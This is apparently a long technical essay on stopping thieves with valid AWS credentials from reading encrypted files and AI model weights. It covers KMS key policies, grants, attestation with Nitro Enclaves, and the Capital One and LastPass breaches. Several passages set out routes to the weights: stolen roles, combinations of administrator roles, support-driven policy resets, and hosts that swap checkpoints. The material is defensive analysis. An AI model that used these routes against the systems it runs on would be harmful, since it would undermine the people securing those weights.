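The tutorial sets up three roles. The storage administrator manages the bucket but is not meant to read the files, the key administrator manages the key but can't decrypt with it, and the application reads the files but can't change either policy. Paco Hope, the AWS consultant who wrote the tutorial, tests this setup by removing the application from the key policy without changing the storage rules. The application's uploads and downloads then fail.

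A mistake in the tutorial also shows this. The rule meant to stop the storage administrator from reading files names the bucket but not the objects in it, which AWS treats as separate resources. Another rule allows the storage administrator every S3 action, so anyone who copied the tutorial would have given that role the storage permission for every file. The key policy does not name the storage administrator, so a download would still fail unless something else gives that role the key permission.

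### How AWS decides who may use a key

A role can get permission to use the key in three ways. The key policy can name the role. The role's identity policy, which lists what the role may do across AWS, can allow it to decrypt. Or the role can have a grant, a separate permission for one key that a program can create on request and withdraw later.

AWS explains how these combine in its guide to troubleshooting key permissions. For a role in the same account as the key, the rule is:

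- K = (P or (D and I) or G) and not X

The letters stand for the following statements:

- K: the role has the key permission
- P: the key policy names the role
- D: the key policy lets identity policies in the account decide
- I: the role's identity policy allows it to decrypt with this key
- G: the role has a grant
- X: some policy denies the request, such as a limit set for the whole organisation

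The guide gives the example of Alice, who can't use a key in her own account. The key policy lets identity policies grant access to the key, but Alice's identity policy doesn't mention the key and she has no grant. Adding one line to her identity policy would give her access. If the key policy didn't let identity policies grant access, that line would have no effect.

The rule is stricter when the role and the key are in different accounts, because both the key policy and the role's identity policy must allow the request. In a second example, Bob uses a key that belongs to another account. The key's owner has allowed Bob's whole account in the key policy, leaving that account's administrators to decide which of its roles may use the key.

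### Why the root statement weakens the key policy

D is true by default. According to AWS's *Default key policy*, when a program creates a key without specifying a policy, the key gets a policy with one statement, which allows "root" to do everything with the key. A key created in the AWS console, the website where customers manage their accounts, gets the same statement followed by lists of administrators and users.

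In a key policy, "root" stands for the whole account, although the word normally means the root user, the original login with unlimited rights. The statement lets the account's administrators grant access to the key through identity policies. AWS includes the statement to prevent lockouts. If a key policy names only one user and someone deletes that user, nobody in the account can manage the key.

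The statement also lets anyone who can edit identity policies give any role the key permission without changing the key policy. The same person can usually grant storage permissions too. S3 and the key service still make separate checks, but an administrator can satisfy both with one mistake, such as giving a role an identity policy that allows every action on every service.

Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* shows a key policy with two statements, the root statement and a strict one that lets a single verified program use the key. Any role whose identity policy allows it can also use the key, though a reader might assume that only the root user and that program can. Hope's tutorial has the same weakness because it creates the key in the console, which adds the root statement, and never removes that statement. Hope writes that no other identity will be able to read the bucket,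 but this is true only as long as no other identity policy in the account allows decryption.

Trail of Bits recommends naming a specific administrator instead of root, or denying access to everyone except the root user. AWS has published a replacement statement that keeps the root user's access but prevents identity policies from granting further access. AWS's *Best practices for IAM policies* advises customers to grant permissions in key policies whenever possible.

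According to AWS, a customer who wants to find out who can use a key has to check the key policy, every grant and potentially every identity policy. A key shared through AWS's resource-sharing tool has a second key policy, which AWS maintains. This second policy can only allow access, and a denial in the customer's own policy overrides it.

### What each control does to a thief with a valid role

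If the key policy names only the roles that need the data, and identity policies can't grant other roles access to the key, a thief needs credentials for one of the named roles to get plaintext and will get an error with any other.

An explicit denial protects against later mistakes. It overrides every permission, including grants, so a customer can deny decryption to everyone except two named roles. If a colleague later attaches a broad identity policy to a third role, a thief using that role still can't decrypt the data. The denial does not stop a thief using one of the two exempt roles.

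A key policy can also limit which objects a role may decrypt. S3 sends the key service a label, called the encryption context, with each data key, and a policy can require a particular label. AWS's *Least-privilege permissions* calls such conditions the most effective way to limit a role to what it needs. For example, a bank could let its fraud-detection program decrypt only objects in the transactions folder. A thief with that program's role couldn't read credit card applications, even if the role had the storage permission for the whole bucket.

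A thief doesn't need to know the label, because S3 stores it unencrypted and supplies it with each read. Policy conditions that check the label are also easy to get wrong. AWS warns that one unsuitable operator would allow requests with no label, and the key service now returns an error when a customer tries to save such a policy.

Another condition restricts a key to requests that come through a particular service, such as S3. It stops a thief who sends a copied encrypted data key directly to the key service, but not one who downloads the file through S3, because S3 then makes the request to the key service on the thief's behalf.

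The money-saving option that keeps an intermediate key inside S3 weakens several of these controls. With the option on, the label identifies only the bucket, so conditions that match particular objects stop working, and AWS tells customers to rewrite them before turning it on. Log entries also identify only the bucket. According to AWS, S3 shares the intermediate key between sessions of the same role. If an application has just been reading files, a thief who starts a new session with its role may be able to read more of them without S3 contacting the key service.

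With the option off, the key service logs the role and object for each decryption. These logs can help a company detect a theft, but a thief who uses an application's role leaves entries much like the application's own. The company has to notice an unusual volume, time or origin of requests, which Capital One failed to do in 2019.

Once a company notices the theft, it can disable the key, which becomes unusable almost at once, according to AWS's *Enable and disable keys*. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* adds that data keys already in use keep working, so a server with an encrypted virtual disk attached can go on using the disk until someone detaches it. But S3 normally requests a data key again for each object, so a thief partway through downloading a 1,000-file checkpoint would lose access at about the next file. The thief would keep the files already downloaded, and every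 legitimate application would lose access too.

The company can instead remove only the stolen role from the key policy, which stops one application rather than all of them. It may need to do this if it has guarded against accidental shutdowns. An example policy from AWS forbids anyone to disable a key used within the last 90 days, which would include any key that a thief is using.

### Approval by two people

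A company could also require a second person's approval. AWS offers this for a few operations, and in April 2026 extended it to the import of root certificates, which determine what other keys a payment system trusts (AWS, 2026). Two or more people must approve the import, even if the requester already has permission. A thief with a valid role would have to wait for their approval, and the request might expose the thief.

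The approvers' accounts can be a weak point. Until February 2026, an identity administrator could reset an approver's credentials and vote in their place. AWS (2026) closed this gap by emailing approvers a six-digit code, which they must enter within ten minutes.

AWS does not offer multi-party approval for decryption. AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* lists only operations in its backup and payment services, not decrypting with a master key or changing a key policy. A customer can build something similar with grants by leaving regular readers out of the key policy. Anyone who needs the data then asks a key administrator, who creates a grant and revokes it afterwards. AWS recommends time-limited grants when the group of people who need a key changes often.

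Companies can also split the key administrator's login between two people. AWS suggests giving one person the password and another the device that confirms the login. Payment-card companies already work under similar rules. AWS's *PCI DSS Security Maturity Model*, a guide to the card industry's security standard, tells auditors to check for dual control, which requires two people to perform a sensitive operation on a key. This requirement applies to handling keys, so two people don't have to approve each read of the data.

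### The Capital One theft under three key policies

The public record neither confirms nor rules out that Capital One used a customer-managed key. Assuming it did, the table compares the WAF role that Thompson took over with the role of software that processes credit card applications.

| Key policy | Thief with the WAF role | Thief with the card application's role |
|---|---|---|
| Default, including the root statement | Plaintext if the role's identity policy allows decryption, otherwise an error | Plaintext |
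| Open only to the card application | Error | Plaintext |
| Open only after a second person approves | Error | Error, unless an approval is in force |

Under the default key policy, the WAF role's identity policy determines whether the role can decrypt the files. If the identity policy allowed only storage actions, the key service would have refused to decrypt them. But administrators often give a role broad permissions to get an application working, and a permission to decrypt with any key would have been enough under the default key policy. If the bank had instead used the key that AWS creates for each account, the WAF role would have needed only the storage permission.

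If only the card application had been allowed to use the key, Thompson could have listed the bank's folders but not read the files. The firewall probably would have kept working without it, since the FBI complaint gives the access history of one stolen file, and the firewall had apparently not needed that file.

The bank would also have needed suitable keys. Thompson's list had more than 700 folders, which presumably served many applications. If they had all shared one key, its policy would have had to allow every application's role, and perhaps the WAF role too, since the firewall may have needed one of the files. Separate keys would have made the lists of roles shorter, but someone would have had to maintain them. If the person at the bank who gave the firewall access to credit card applications had also written the key policy, they might have made the same mistake again.

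Requiring a second person's approval would have stopped both thieves most of the time. It would be impractical for software that processes new credit card applications all day, but it might suit old records. The stolen applications went back to 2005, and the bank presumably seldom needed the oldest ones. The bank could have kept those under a separate key and approved access for a few hours at a time. Approving access for the card software would not have helped a thief who had only the WAF role, because a grant names the role that may use the key.

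### A checkpoint store with five roles

The same controls can protect the two-terabyte checkpoint. Suppose a company stores it on S3 in 1,000 files under a customer-managed key, without the root statement or intermediate keys. The training program writes the weights, and the inference server loads them to answer users' questions. Researchers sometimes need the weights for experiments and must request a temporary grant each time. Two administrators manage the bucket and the key.

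| Role | Can upload | Storage permission | Key permission | Policy it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | Yes | No | Yes, for large uploads | None |
| Inference server | No | Yes | Yes | None |
| Researcher | No | Yes | Only during a grant | None |
| Storage administrator | No | No | No | Bucket policy |
| Key administrator | No | No | No | Key policy, and can create grants |

A thief who steals the inference server's role can read the weights without any other role. A thief with the researcher's role can do so only during a grant. None of the other three roles is sufficient by itself to read the checkpoint already in the bucket.

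If a thief steals two roles, any pair that includes the inference server can read the weights, which leaves six pairs to check. The table covers the case where the researcher has no grant at the time.

| Stolen pair | Can the thief read the weights? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Writer and researcher | No | Neither role has both permissions |
| Writer and storage administrator | Yes | The administrator can give the writer the storage permission |
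| Writer and key administrator | No | Neither can provide the storage permission |
| Researcher and storage administrator | No | Neither can provide the key permission |
| Researcher and key administrator | Yes | The administrator can give the researcher the key permission |
| Storage and key administrators | Yes | Together they can give both permissions to any role, even one in the thief's own account |

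In the first row, the writer has the key permission and the researcher has the storage permission. According to AWS, the role that requests a file must itself be allowed to decrypt it, so a thief with both roles can't combine their permissions to read the file. On Google Cloud or Azure, where key permissions don't distinguish between readers, the researcher's role alone would be enough to read it.

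A program that only uploads files shouldn't need permission to decrypt them. Hope's tutorial describes write-only roles, which can encrypt new files but not read old ones, and suggests them for programs that deliver security logs. But common tools automatically upload large files in parts, according to AWS's *Why can't I upload a large file to Amazon S3*. AWS's *CreateMultipartUpload* states that the uploader then needs permission to decrypt with the key, because S3 has to decrypt and read the parts before it can complete the file. A company that starts with a write-only role may therefore add the decrypt permission after its first checkpoint fails to upload.

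A multipart upload requires the writer to have permission to decrypt with the key, but the company can avoid multipart uploads because each file in this example is 2 GB, small enough for S3 to accept in one piece. The writer then needs only permission to generate new data keys, and a thief with the writer and storage administrator roles can no longer read the weights. If the company prefers multipart uploads, it can explicitly deny downloads in the writer's identity policy, which the storage administrator can't override by changing the bucket policy.

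Neither solution works if the training program has to read its own checkpoints, as it does when resuming after a crash. Amazon's connector for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, saves and loads checkpoints on S3, according to its page on PyPI, a public library of Python software. A training program that uses both functions needs both permissions, which makes it as valuable to a thief as the inference server. The company could give the loading step a separate role that is available only during restarts.

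The storage administrator can't read the existing checkpoint alone but might be able to read the next one. If an upload doesn't specify a key, S3 uses the bucket's default encryption, which the storage administrator controls. A thief with that role could switch the default to a service-managed key, wait for the next checkpoint and give an outside account the storage permission. The writer can prevent this by naming the customer-managed key in every upload, which overrides the bucket's default. Hope's tutorial includes a bucket rule that refuses uploads under any other key. The rule catches mistakes, but the storage administrator can remove it.

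A condition on the encryption context could restrict the inference server to the checkpoint it currently runs. A thief using the server's role could still take that model, but not unreleased models in the same bucket, even if the storage administrator had mistakenly opened the whole bucket to that role. The company would have to update the condition for each new model. It would also have to leave intermediate keys off, which should be affordable for a checkpoint of only 1,000 files.

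Nearly every account also has an identity administrator, who decides what each role may do and who may assume it. That administrator could add themselves to the trust policy of the inference server's role, assume the role and read the weights without changing the bucket policy or the key policy. A company that separates control of storage from control of keys but leaves one person in charge of all the roles has not separated duties. AWS advises strong controls on who can edit identity policies and attach them to roles.

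### Who can change the key policy

Key administrators normally can't decrypt, but AWS warns that they can give themselves and others permissions that the key policy doesn't list. If the policy depends on tags attached to the key, changing a tag can also grant permissions. Hope's tutorial denies decryption in the key administrator's identity policy, which stops the administrator from decrypting directly but not from adding another role to the key policy.

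The tutorial also suggests keeping the key in a separate account, so that not even the root user of the data account can change the key policy. This helps against a thief who gains administrator access to the data account, as long as the key policy names particular roles. If the policy allows the whole data account, as in Bob's case, that account's administrators can still choose who uses the key. Even a policy that names roles can't stop an identity administrator in the data account from assuming one of those roles.

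Trail of Bits describes a stricter key policy that no one is allowed to change. The customer has to bypass a safety check to save it, and then can't easily correct mistakes or give a new application access. Even this policy isn't permanent, because AWS Support can restore a key's default policy at the owner's request. Trail of Bits doesn't know how AWS verifies these requests.

In *KMS Key Policy Privilege Escalation*, Wittig (2024) explained how someone with full administrator rights in an account could persuade AWS Support to reset the policy of a key they had no right to manage. AWS confirmed the request using the account's contact details, which the same administrator could change. The method worked only on keys without the root statement, so it affected customers who had removed that statement to protect a key. With the statement in place, an administrator would not need AWS Support,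 because an identity policy would be enough.

Wittig thinks AWS should not be able to reset key policies. Without resets, however, a customer who deleted the last key administrator could permanently lose the ability to manage the key. As a precaution, he suggests restricting who can change the account's contact details. He also suggests relying on identity policies alone, which would give up the separate control that Amazon recommends. A thief who has only an application's role can't get a key policy reset, since that requires administrator rights and several hours of dealing with AWS staff.

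A thief with the role of an application that reads the data does not need to change the key policy, because the role must already have both permissions for the application to work. Hope writes that his application role is only for programs running on AWS servers, not for any program that has its credentials, but none of the policies in his tutorial enforces this. Without a policy condition restricting which networks the role can be used from, a thief could copy its credentials from the server and use them elsewhere, as Thompson did with the WAF role.

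## The view that data should be encrypted before it reaches storage

S3 can give a thief plaintext because it can get the file decrypted. If the customer's own program encrypts the file before upload, S3 can return only ciphertext. The password managers LastPass and pCloud Pass protect their users' passwords this way, and intruders have copied encrypted data from both.

### Encrypting in the customer's own program

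Client-side encryption can use the same envelope pattern as S3, except that the customer's program wraps the data key DK with a key CK that the customer controls, so W = Enc(CK, DK). A thief with only the storage permission gets the encrypted file C and the wrapped key W, but can't recover DK without CK. If the customer accidentally makes the bucket public, anyone can download C and W, but they can't decrypt them without CK either. The thief does keep a copy of the encrypted file. With server-side encryption under a customer-managed key, a thief who lacks permission to use that key gets an error and receives no data.

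This is less convenient for the customer. AWS services can't search, convert or analyse files they can't read, and every program that needs the data must have some way to use CK. If the customer loses CK, the data can't be recovered.

In his essay on stored data, Schneier originally saw little point in encrypting a database that a website queries all day, because the website needs the key too. After readers objected, he conceded in 2010 that a separate encryption device helps, since an attacker then has to steal both the key and the database. He added that this makes theft "only harder in a computer-security sense and not in a cryptography sense". The attacker has to break into a second system, which is far easier than breaking the cipher.

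### Keys held outside the provider's key service

Some companies keep a master key, XK, on their own hardware and let the cloud provider's key service use it. AWS calls this an external key store. The data key DK is encrypted first with the key service's own key, MK, and then with XK, which gives W = Enc(XK, Enc(MK, DK)). When a program requests a file, the key service checks that the program's role has permission to use the key, then sends W to the company's hardware, which removes the outer layer of encryption. The key service removes the inner layer, and S3 decrypts the file as usual.

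A thief with a valid role can still get plaintext when the key is held externally, just as with an ordinary customer-managed key. The customer's hardware can check which role a request comes from and refuse it, but it has to accept the application's role or the application won't work. An external key mainly lets the customer cut off the provider, for instance if a court orders AWS to hand over data. It also adds a delay to each use of the key, and an outage at the customer's end makes the files unavailable.

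With client-side encryption, neither S3 nor the key service needs to use the customer's key to serve a read. How much this helps against a stolen role depends on whether that role can also obtain the key.

| Arrangement | Thief with only the storage permission | Thief with the application's role |
|---|---|---|
| External key that the key service calls on | Error | Plaintext |
| Client-side encryption, with a key the role can use | Ciphertext | Ciphertext and the means to decrypt it |
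| Client-side encryption, with a key the role cannot use | Ciphertext | Ciphertext |

The last row applies to a thief who has copied the role's credentials and is using them from elsewhere. A thief who controls the application's server can take the key or the decrypted data from its memory.

### How an intruder got the LastPass backups

LastPass stores its customers' passwords and private notes in encrypted vaults. In 2022 an intruder copied its backups from S3. LastPass supplied S3 with a key for each request, so S3 decrypted the backups for anyone who had both that key and the right credentials. Most of the vaults' contents had a second layer of encryption, which each customer's device had added before sending the data to LastPass.

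The fullest account is *Penalty Notice LastPass UK Limited* (2025), in which the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, fined LastPass's UK subsidiary £1,228,283. An attacker needed three secrets to get through S3's encryption.

| Secret | Where LastPass kept it | Where the intruder got it |
|---|---|---|
| Storage key, in encrypted form | A source code repository | Code stolen through a developer's laptop |
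| Key to decrypt the storage key | The work vaults of four senior engineers | One engineer's vault |
| AWS access key | Separately from the source code | The same engineer's vault |

By the time LastPass noticed the intrusion on 11 August 2022, the intruder had used the developer's laptop to take 14 of about 200 code repositories. LastPass replaced its AWS access keys within a week but kept the storage key, because it believed the encrypted copy was useless to the intruder. Replacing the storage key would also have been more work, since S3 has to re-encrypt every file when a customer changes this kind of key.

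By then an intruder had already broken into the home computer of one of the four engineers through a known flaw in Plex, a program for streaming films and music. LastPass's chief executive, Toubba (2023), wrote in *Security Incident Update and Recommended Actions* that the intruder had used information from the first theft to choose targets. Software on the computer recorded the engineer's master password. The intruder got past the second login check with a stolen cookie that marked the device as trusted, then exported the engineer's work vault on 20 August, two days after LastPass had finished replacing the access keys.

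OIPC, the privacy regulator in Alberta, Canada, quotes LastPass as saying that the vault held notes "with access and decryption keys". LastPass had kept the storage key separate from the key that unlocked it, but one person's vault contained everything the intruder still lacked. Gentles, Fields and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Breaking the Vault* that the intruder targeted a senior engineer to get immediate access, instead of starting with a junior employee and working up.

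AWS's logs show the intruder copying data until 22 September. An automated alert in mid-October went to a mailing list made up almost entirely of staff from a sister company, and LastPass's security team did not hear about it until 2 November. The ICO blamed LastPass for letting senior staff open their work vaults on personal devices and link their personal and work accounts so that one master password opened both.

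### What the intruder could read

Once the intruder had all three secrets, S3's encryption no longer protected any data. Only the data to which LastPass had applied the second layer remained protected.

| Data | Who could decrypt them | What the intruder got |
|---|---|---|
| Usernames, passwords and notes in vaults | Only the customer | Ciphertext |
| Addresses of the websites in vaults | LastPass | Plaintext |
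| Names, billing addresses, emails, phone numbers and IP addresses | LastPass | Plaintext |
| Database for second-factor logins | LastPass, with a separately stored key | Ciphertext and the key |

This is about as close to a controlled comparison as a real theft gets. The same person copied the same backups with the same credentials, and only the fields that customers' devices had encrypted came out as ciphertext. The website addresses may have done further harm by showing the thief which vaults belonged to people with cryptocurrency accounts.

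Protection was weaker for some business customers whose employees logged in through the employer's own system. For these accounts, LastPass's software built the vault key from separate parts, one of which was in the stolen login database. *LastPass breach update* (2023), a critical analysis of the company's disclosures, concluded that the attackers might be able to decrypt these companies' data without guessing any passwords. They would still have needed the remaining part of the key.

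### Guessing the master passwords

For ordinary customers, the key to a vault came from the master password. The customer's device put the password through many rounds of a scrambling function, along with the username:

- VK = KDF(password, username, rounds)
- stolen vault data = Enc(VK, vault data)

LastPass never had the password or VK. But someone with a stolen vault can guess a password, compute VK and check whether it works. LastPass cannot slow them down or lock them out. The rounds make each guess take more computation. The default was 100,100 rounds in 2022, and LastPass has since raised it to 600,000.

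A thief who can make a million guesses a second could try the billion most likely passwords in about 17 minutes. Trying every 12-character password made of random letters, digits and symbols would take about 15 billion years, because there are 94^12, or roughly 5 × 10^23, of them. An account with 5,000 rounds instead of 100,100 could be cracked about 20 times as fast, which matters a lot for a mediocre password but makes no practical difference for a random one.

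KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that researchers Nick Bax and Taylor Monahan had linked dozens of large cryptocurrency thefts to the vaults. Every victim had used LastPass's notes to store the secret phrase that controls a cryptocurrency wallet, and none showed the usual signs of such a theft, such as a hijacked email or phone account. Many had fairly simple master passwords and old accounts, which tended to have far fewer rounds. In March 2025, US federal agents told a court they had reached the same conclusion about a $150 million theft from January 2024.

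The thefts went on for years. *TRM Traces Stolen Crypto from 2022 LastPass Breach*, by TRM Labs, which sells cryptocurrency tracing, follows more than $35 million, including about $7 million from a wave of thefts the company identified in September 2025. LastPass says nobody has shown it conclusive evidence linking the thefts to the breach, and the ICO saw no evidence that anyone had read the encrypted vault data. The case for a link is circumstantial, but it is hard to think of another explanation for what the victims had in common.

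Changing the master password after the theft did not help, because the stolen copy still opened with the old one. Customers had to change every password in the vault and move their cryptocurrency to new wallets.

### The pCloud Pass breach

On 27 November 2026, attackers got into the systems of pCloud Pass, a password manager from the Swiss storage company pCloud. The company first told users that their data had "not been compromised". *pCloud Pass breach reached deeper than first disclosed* (Markovic, 2026) reports that days later the company told customers the attackers could see their email addresses and a fully encrypted copy of their data. pCloud says it never receives or stores users' master passwords.

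If pCloud's account is complete, its design protected more data than LastPass's did, because only the email addresses were readable. The attackers had access for hours, while those at LastPass copied data for about a month. One user asked what would stop the attackers from guessing master passwords. As with LastPass, the only protections are the strength of each password and the computation each guess requires. Some users complained that someone had logged in to their accounts despite two-factor authentication. A login alone would not decrypt a vault if the master password never leaves the user's device.

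Both companies depend on their customers' devices to decrypt data. LastPass's customers use their vaults on millions of devices, so an intruder who takes over one device gets one person's passwords. An AI company that encrypts its model has far fewer places for a thief to attack, but each holds the whole model.

### Why a model's weights are harder to protect

Client-side encryption suits the two-terabyte checkpoint while it is in storage. Because the company encrypts the 1,000 files before uploading them, a thief with the storage administrator's role, or any other role with only the storage permission, gets only ciphertext.

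Encrypting data before upload can also solve the problem that a training program needs permission to decrypt in order to upload large files in parts. The company gives the program a public key, which can wrap data keys but not unwrap them, and keeps the matching private key elsewhere. S3 can assemble the parts without decrypting the company's layer. Someone who takes over the training program could still copy the weights from its memory, but couldn't use its key to open older checkpoints.

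Encrypting data before it reaches storage is harder to rely on for an inference server. Capital One could replace Social Security numbers with tokens because most of its programs did not need the real numbers. A model computes its answers by multiplying the user's text, converted to numbers, by its weights, so replacing the weights with tokens would produce wrong answers. Some models use only part of their weights for each word, but they need nearly all of them over many questions. The server therefore has to decrypt the whole checkpoint when it starts and keep the weights in memory while it runs.

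Client-side encryption prevents theft of the weights through storage staff, backup software or leaked storage credentials, but not through the program that decrypts them. A thief who can run programs on the server that decrypts the weights doesn't need access to S3. An AI company can reduce this risk by decrypting the weights only in hardware-protected memory or, in principle, by never decrypting them.

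### Computing on weights that stay encrypted

Secure multi-party computation splits each weight w into random-looking shares and gives them to different servers. In the simplest version, server A holds a random number a, and server B holds b, where w = a + b (mod 2^64). Neither number alone reveals anything about w. To multiply w by an input x, A computes ax, B computes bx, and the sum of their results is wx. Real systems split the input too. Multiplying two split numbers, or applying the other functions that language models use, requires the servers to exchange messages, which accounts for much of the overhead.

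In *PUMA*, Dong and colleagues (2023) ran the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA-7B in this way on three servers. Each token, a word or part of a word, took about five minutes, so a 500-token answer would take about 42 hours. In *Sigma*, Gupta and colleagues (2023) used two machines with graphics processors and reported 44 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, after a preparatory phase. An ordinary server can produce dozens of tokens a second from models of this size.

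Homomorphic encryption needs only one server, which computes directly on ciphertext and produces an encrypted answer. *THOR* (Moon et al., 2024) took about ten minutes on one graphics processor to run BERT-base, a language model with only 110 million parameters, on a text of 128 tokens. It encrypted the user's text but left the model's weights readable on the server. The usual aim of this research is to hide users' data from the company running the model. Hiding the weights as well would make the computation slower, because multiplying two encrypted numbers takes longer than multiplying an encrypted number by a plain one.

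These results are two or three years old, and newer methods and hardware have probably reduced the overhead. But a system thousands of times slower than normal would still be hundreds of times slower after a tenfold improvement, and the checkpoint in the example has a trillion parameters. Splitting the weights also just increases the number of servers a thief has to take over, and in *PUMA*'s design, any two of the three servers have enough shares to reconstruct the model.

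### How long stolen ciphertext stays unreadable

pCloud assured its customers that nobody could read the stolen vaults "with the decryption means available today". A thief can keep ciphertext for decades, so its owner also has to consider the means available later. What matters is which kind of cryptography protects the copy.

AES-256, which encrypts the files themselves, is a symmetric cipher, meaning it uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. The best known general quantum attack would reduce the search from 2^256 keys to about 2^128 steps, which is still far out of reach. Public-key methods such as RSA, which computers use mostly to share symmetric keys, encrypt with one key and decrypt with another. They rely on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve.

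| What the thief has kept | What would let the thief read it |
|---|---|
| A file whose data key has a symmetric wrapping | The wrapping key, or a break of AES-256 |
| A file whose data key has a public-key wrapping | The private key, or a break of the public-key method |
| A recording of an encrypted download | A break of the method that set up the connection's key |
| A vault encrypted under a password | The password |

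S3's own encryption is entirely symmetric, including the master key in the key service. The public key in the training example would weaken the protection, because a thief who had copied C and W could wait for someone to break the public-key method protecting W instead of attacking C directly.

That possibility became more pressing on 2 December 2026, when US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers. It warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to unlock later (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade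 after private warnings*).

Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, and promised to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

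The joint statement does not name any algorithm, give the cost of an attack, or specify whether the weaknesses are in symmetric or public-key methods. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that NIST's own statement of 3 December names no algorithms either. The remedy suggests that the weaknesses are in public-key methods, since NIST's post-quantum standards replace those and leave AES in place, but this is only an inference. Nothing in the joint statement suggests that files encrypted with AES-256 have become readable.

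*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that in the same week, Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on the newer post-quantum standards, but that independent cryptographers said it was not practical. Anthropic says this work is unrelated to the undisclosed weaknesses.

An AI company that wraps its data keys with an older public-key method can switch to a post-quantum one, or to a symmetric key, without re-encrypting the model checkpoint. The switch protects future copies but not those already stolen. Long-term secrecy may matter less for weights than for personal data, since newer models usually overtake a leading model within a year or two, while a Social Security number normally lasts for life.

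If a stolen file's key is wrapped with a symmetric key, the more likely danger is that the thief comes back for the wrapping key, as the LastPass intruder did within days. A company that discovers the theft in time can re-encrypt its own copy under new keys and destroy every copy of the old wrapping key. Destroying a private key is less reliable, because anyone who breaks the public-key method can compute the private key from the public one.

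## The view that keys should be released only to verified programs

A company that encrypts its model before upload still needs a program that can decrypt it. If that program gets its data key from the key service, a thief with the program's role can request the same key. Attestation adds a condition that stolen credentials alone don't satisfy. The key service releases the data key only after it receives a hardware-signed statement identifying the program running in protected memory. The service then encrypts its reply so that only that program can read it.

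### How a Nitro enclave gets its key

Amazon offers attestation through Nitro Enclaves. An enclave is an isolated virtual machine that a customer starts on a rented server. The server's administrators and other programs can't read the enclave's memory. The enclave has no disk or network connection of its own, so the server, called the host, relays everything the enclave sends and receives.

AWS's instructions begin with client-side encryption under a master key MK in the key service, so S3 holds only the encrypted checkpoint C and the wrapped data key W. The company also computes a measurement of the approved program. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. The company writes this value, h₀, into the key policy as a condition for decryption. An example policy from AWS names both the role and the measurement, so a request has to match both. Loading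 the checkpoint then takes seven steps:

1. The host starts the enclave, and Amazon's Nitro system measures the program inside it. Call the result h.
2. The program generates a new pair of keys, a public key PK and a private key SK. SK never leaves the enclave.
3. The Nitro system signs a document A that contains h, PK and the time.
4. The program sends W and A to the key service, in a request signed with the role's temporary credentials.
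5. The key service checks the signature on A, the role's permission, and whether h = h₀.
6. The key service computes DK = Dec(MK, W) and returns R = Enc(PK, DK).
7. The program computes DK = Dec(SK, R) and then the weights M = Dec(DK, C).

The host passes R on but can't open it without SK. AWS supports the same procedure for NitroTPM, which attests a whole virtual server instead of an enclave. Programs that write data can also use this procedure. According to AWS, when an enclave requests a new data key, the response leaves the usual plaintext key field empty and includes a copy of the key that only the enclave's private key can decrypt.

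The company can't leave this encryption to S3. With server-side encryption, S3 requests the data key itself, and it has no attestation document containing a measurement of the company's program.

### Where the thief's request fails

Suppose a thief copies the credentials of the inference server's role and uses them from another computer, as Thompson did with the WAF role. The role has the storage permission, so S3 sends the thief C and W. The thief then asks the key service to unwrap W, and the request fails at step 5. According to AWS, a role has no permission to decrypt if its request lacks an attestation document, because the request can't satisfy the condition in the key policy.

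The thief could try to supply a document.

| Document the thief sends | Key service's response | What the thief gets |
|---|---|---|
| None | Error | Ciphertext from S3 |
| One from the thief's own program, running in a genuine enclave | Error, because h differs from h₀ | Ciphertext from S3 |
| One copied from the approved program within the last five minutes | DK, encrypted under PK | Ciphertext, since the thief lacks SK |
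| One from a copy of the approved program that the thief has started | DK, encrypted under that copy's public key | Use of the program, but no access to its memory |

Trail of Bits points out that the key service accepts a document for five minutes and that nothing ties the document to a particular request. A malicious host could reuse it to have other wrapped keys decrypted. The host couldn't read the replies, but it might pass them to the enclave at the wrong moment to confuse the program.

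In the last row, the thief could ask the model questions but not copy it. An enclave running on the thief's own server might be easier to spy on through side channels (indirect signs such as timing). Trail of Bits notes that a key policy can prevent this by requiring both a named role and an enclave on a server that holds that role.

### Mistakes that undo the check

The check in step 5 protects the weights only if no other route leads to the key permission. In the earlier formula for that permission, the measurement is a condition on P, the statement in the key policy that names the role:

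- K = ((P and h = h₀) or (D and I) or G) and not X

If the default root statement is still in the key policy, any role whose identity policy allows decryption can use the key without an enclave. A grant can have the same effect. A company that tests only whether its enclave can decrypt won't notice, since the enclave works either way. It also has to test that an ordinary role gets an error. An explicit denial of every request without the approved measurement would block both kinds of access.

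A correct policy protects the weights only until someone changes it. An insider who can edit the policy can let another role decrypt directly, without touching the approved program, which would still pass attestation. Trail of Bits considers a check in which developers build a hash of the expected key policy into the enclave's program, and the program compares it with the current policy before each request. The insider could still change the policy just after the comparison, so the company would also have to forbid all changes. Even then, Amazon's support staff can restore the default policy. Trail of Bits suggests a public log of policy changes, so that users would notice a reset, but knows of no such log.

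A hostile host can also attack the enclave through the data it relays. If the enclave requests one checkpoint, the host can supply the C and W of another, and both decrypt without an error if the company encrypted them under the same master key. The host could use this to load an old or unreleased model into a public service. The encryption context prevents this swap as long as the enclave sets the label itself. But a host that also has permission to encrypt or to request new data keys under the master key can still supply its own file with the expected label. Trail of Bits advises companies that need to give such permissions outside the enclave to revoke them after the initial setup.

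Switching the master key would do the most damage to a program that writes data. If a training program requested its data key under a master key controlled by the thief, the thief could decrypt its next checkpoint. Trail of Bits advises developers to write the master key's full name into the measured program and compare it with the name in each reply. A host that alters messages in transit can defeat this comparison, so the enclave should open its own encrypted connection to the key service and accept only Amazon's certificate. Trail of Bits found that one Amazon toolkit for these connections had flaws that let the host attack the enclave, and it tells developers to avoid that toolkit.

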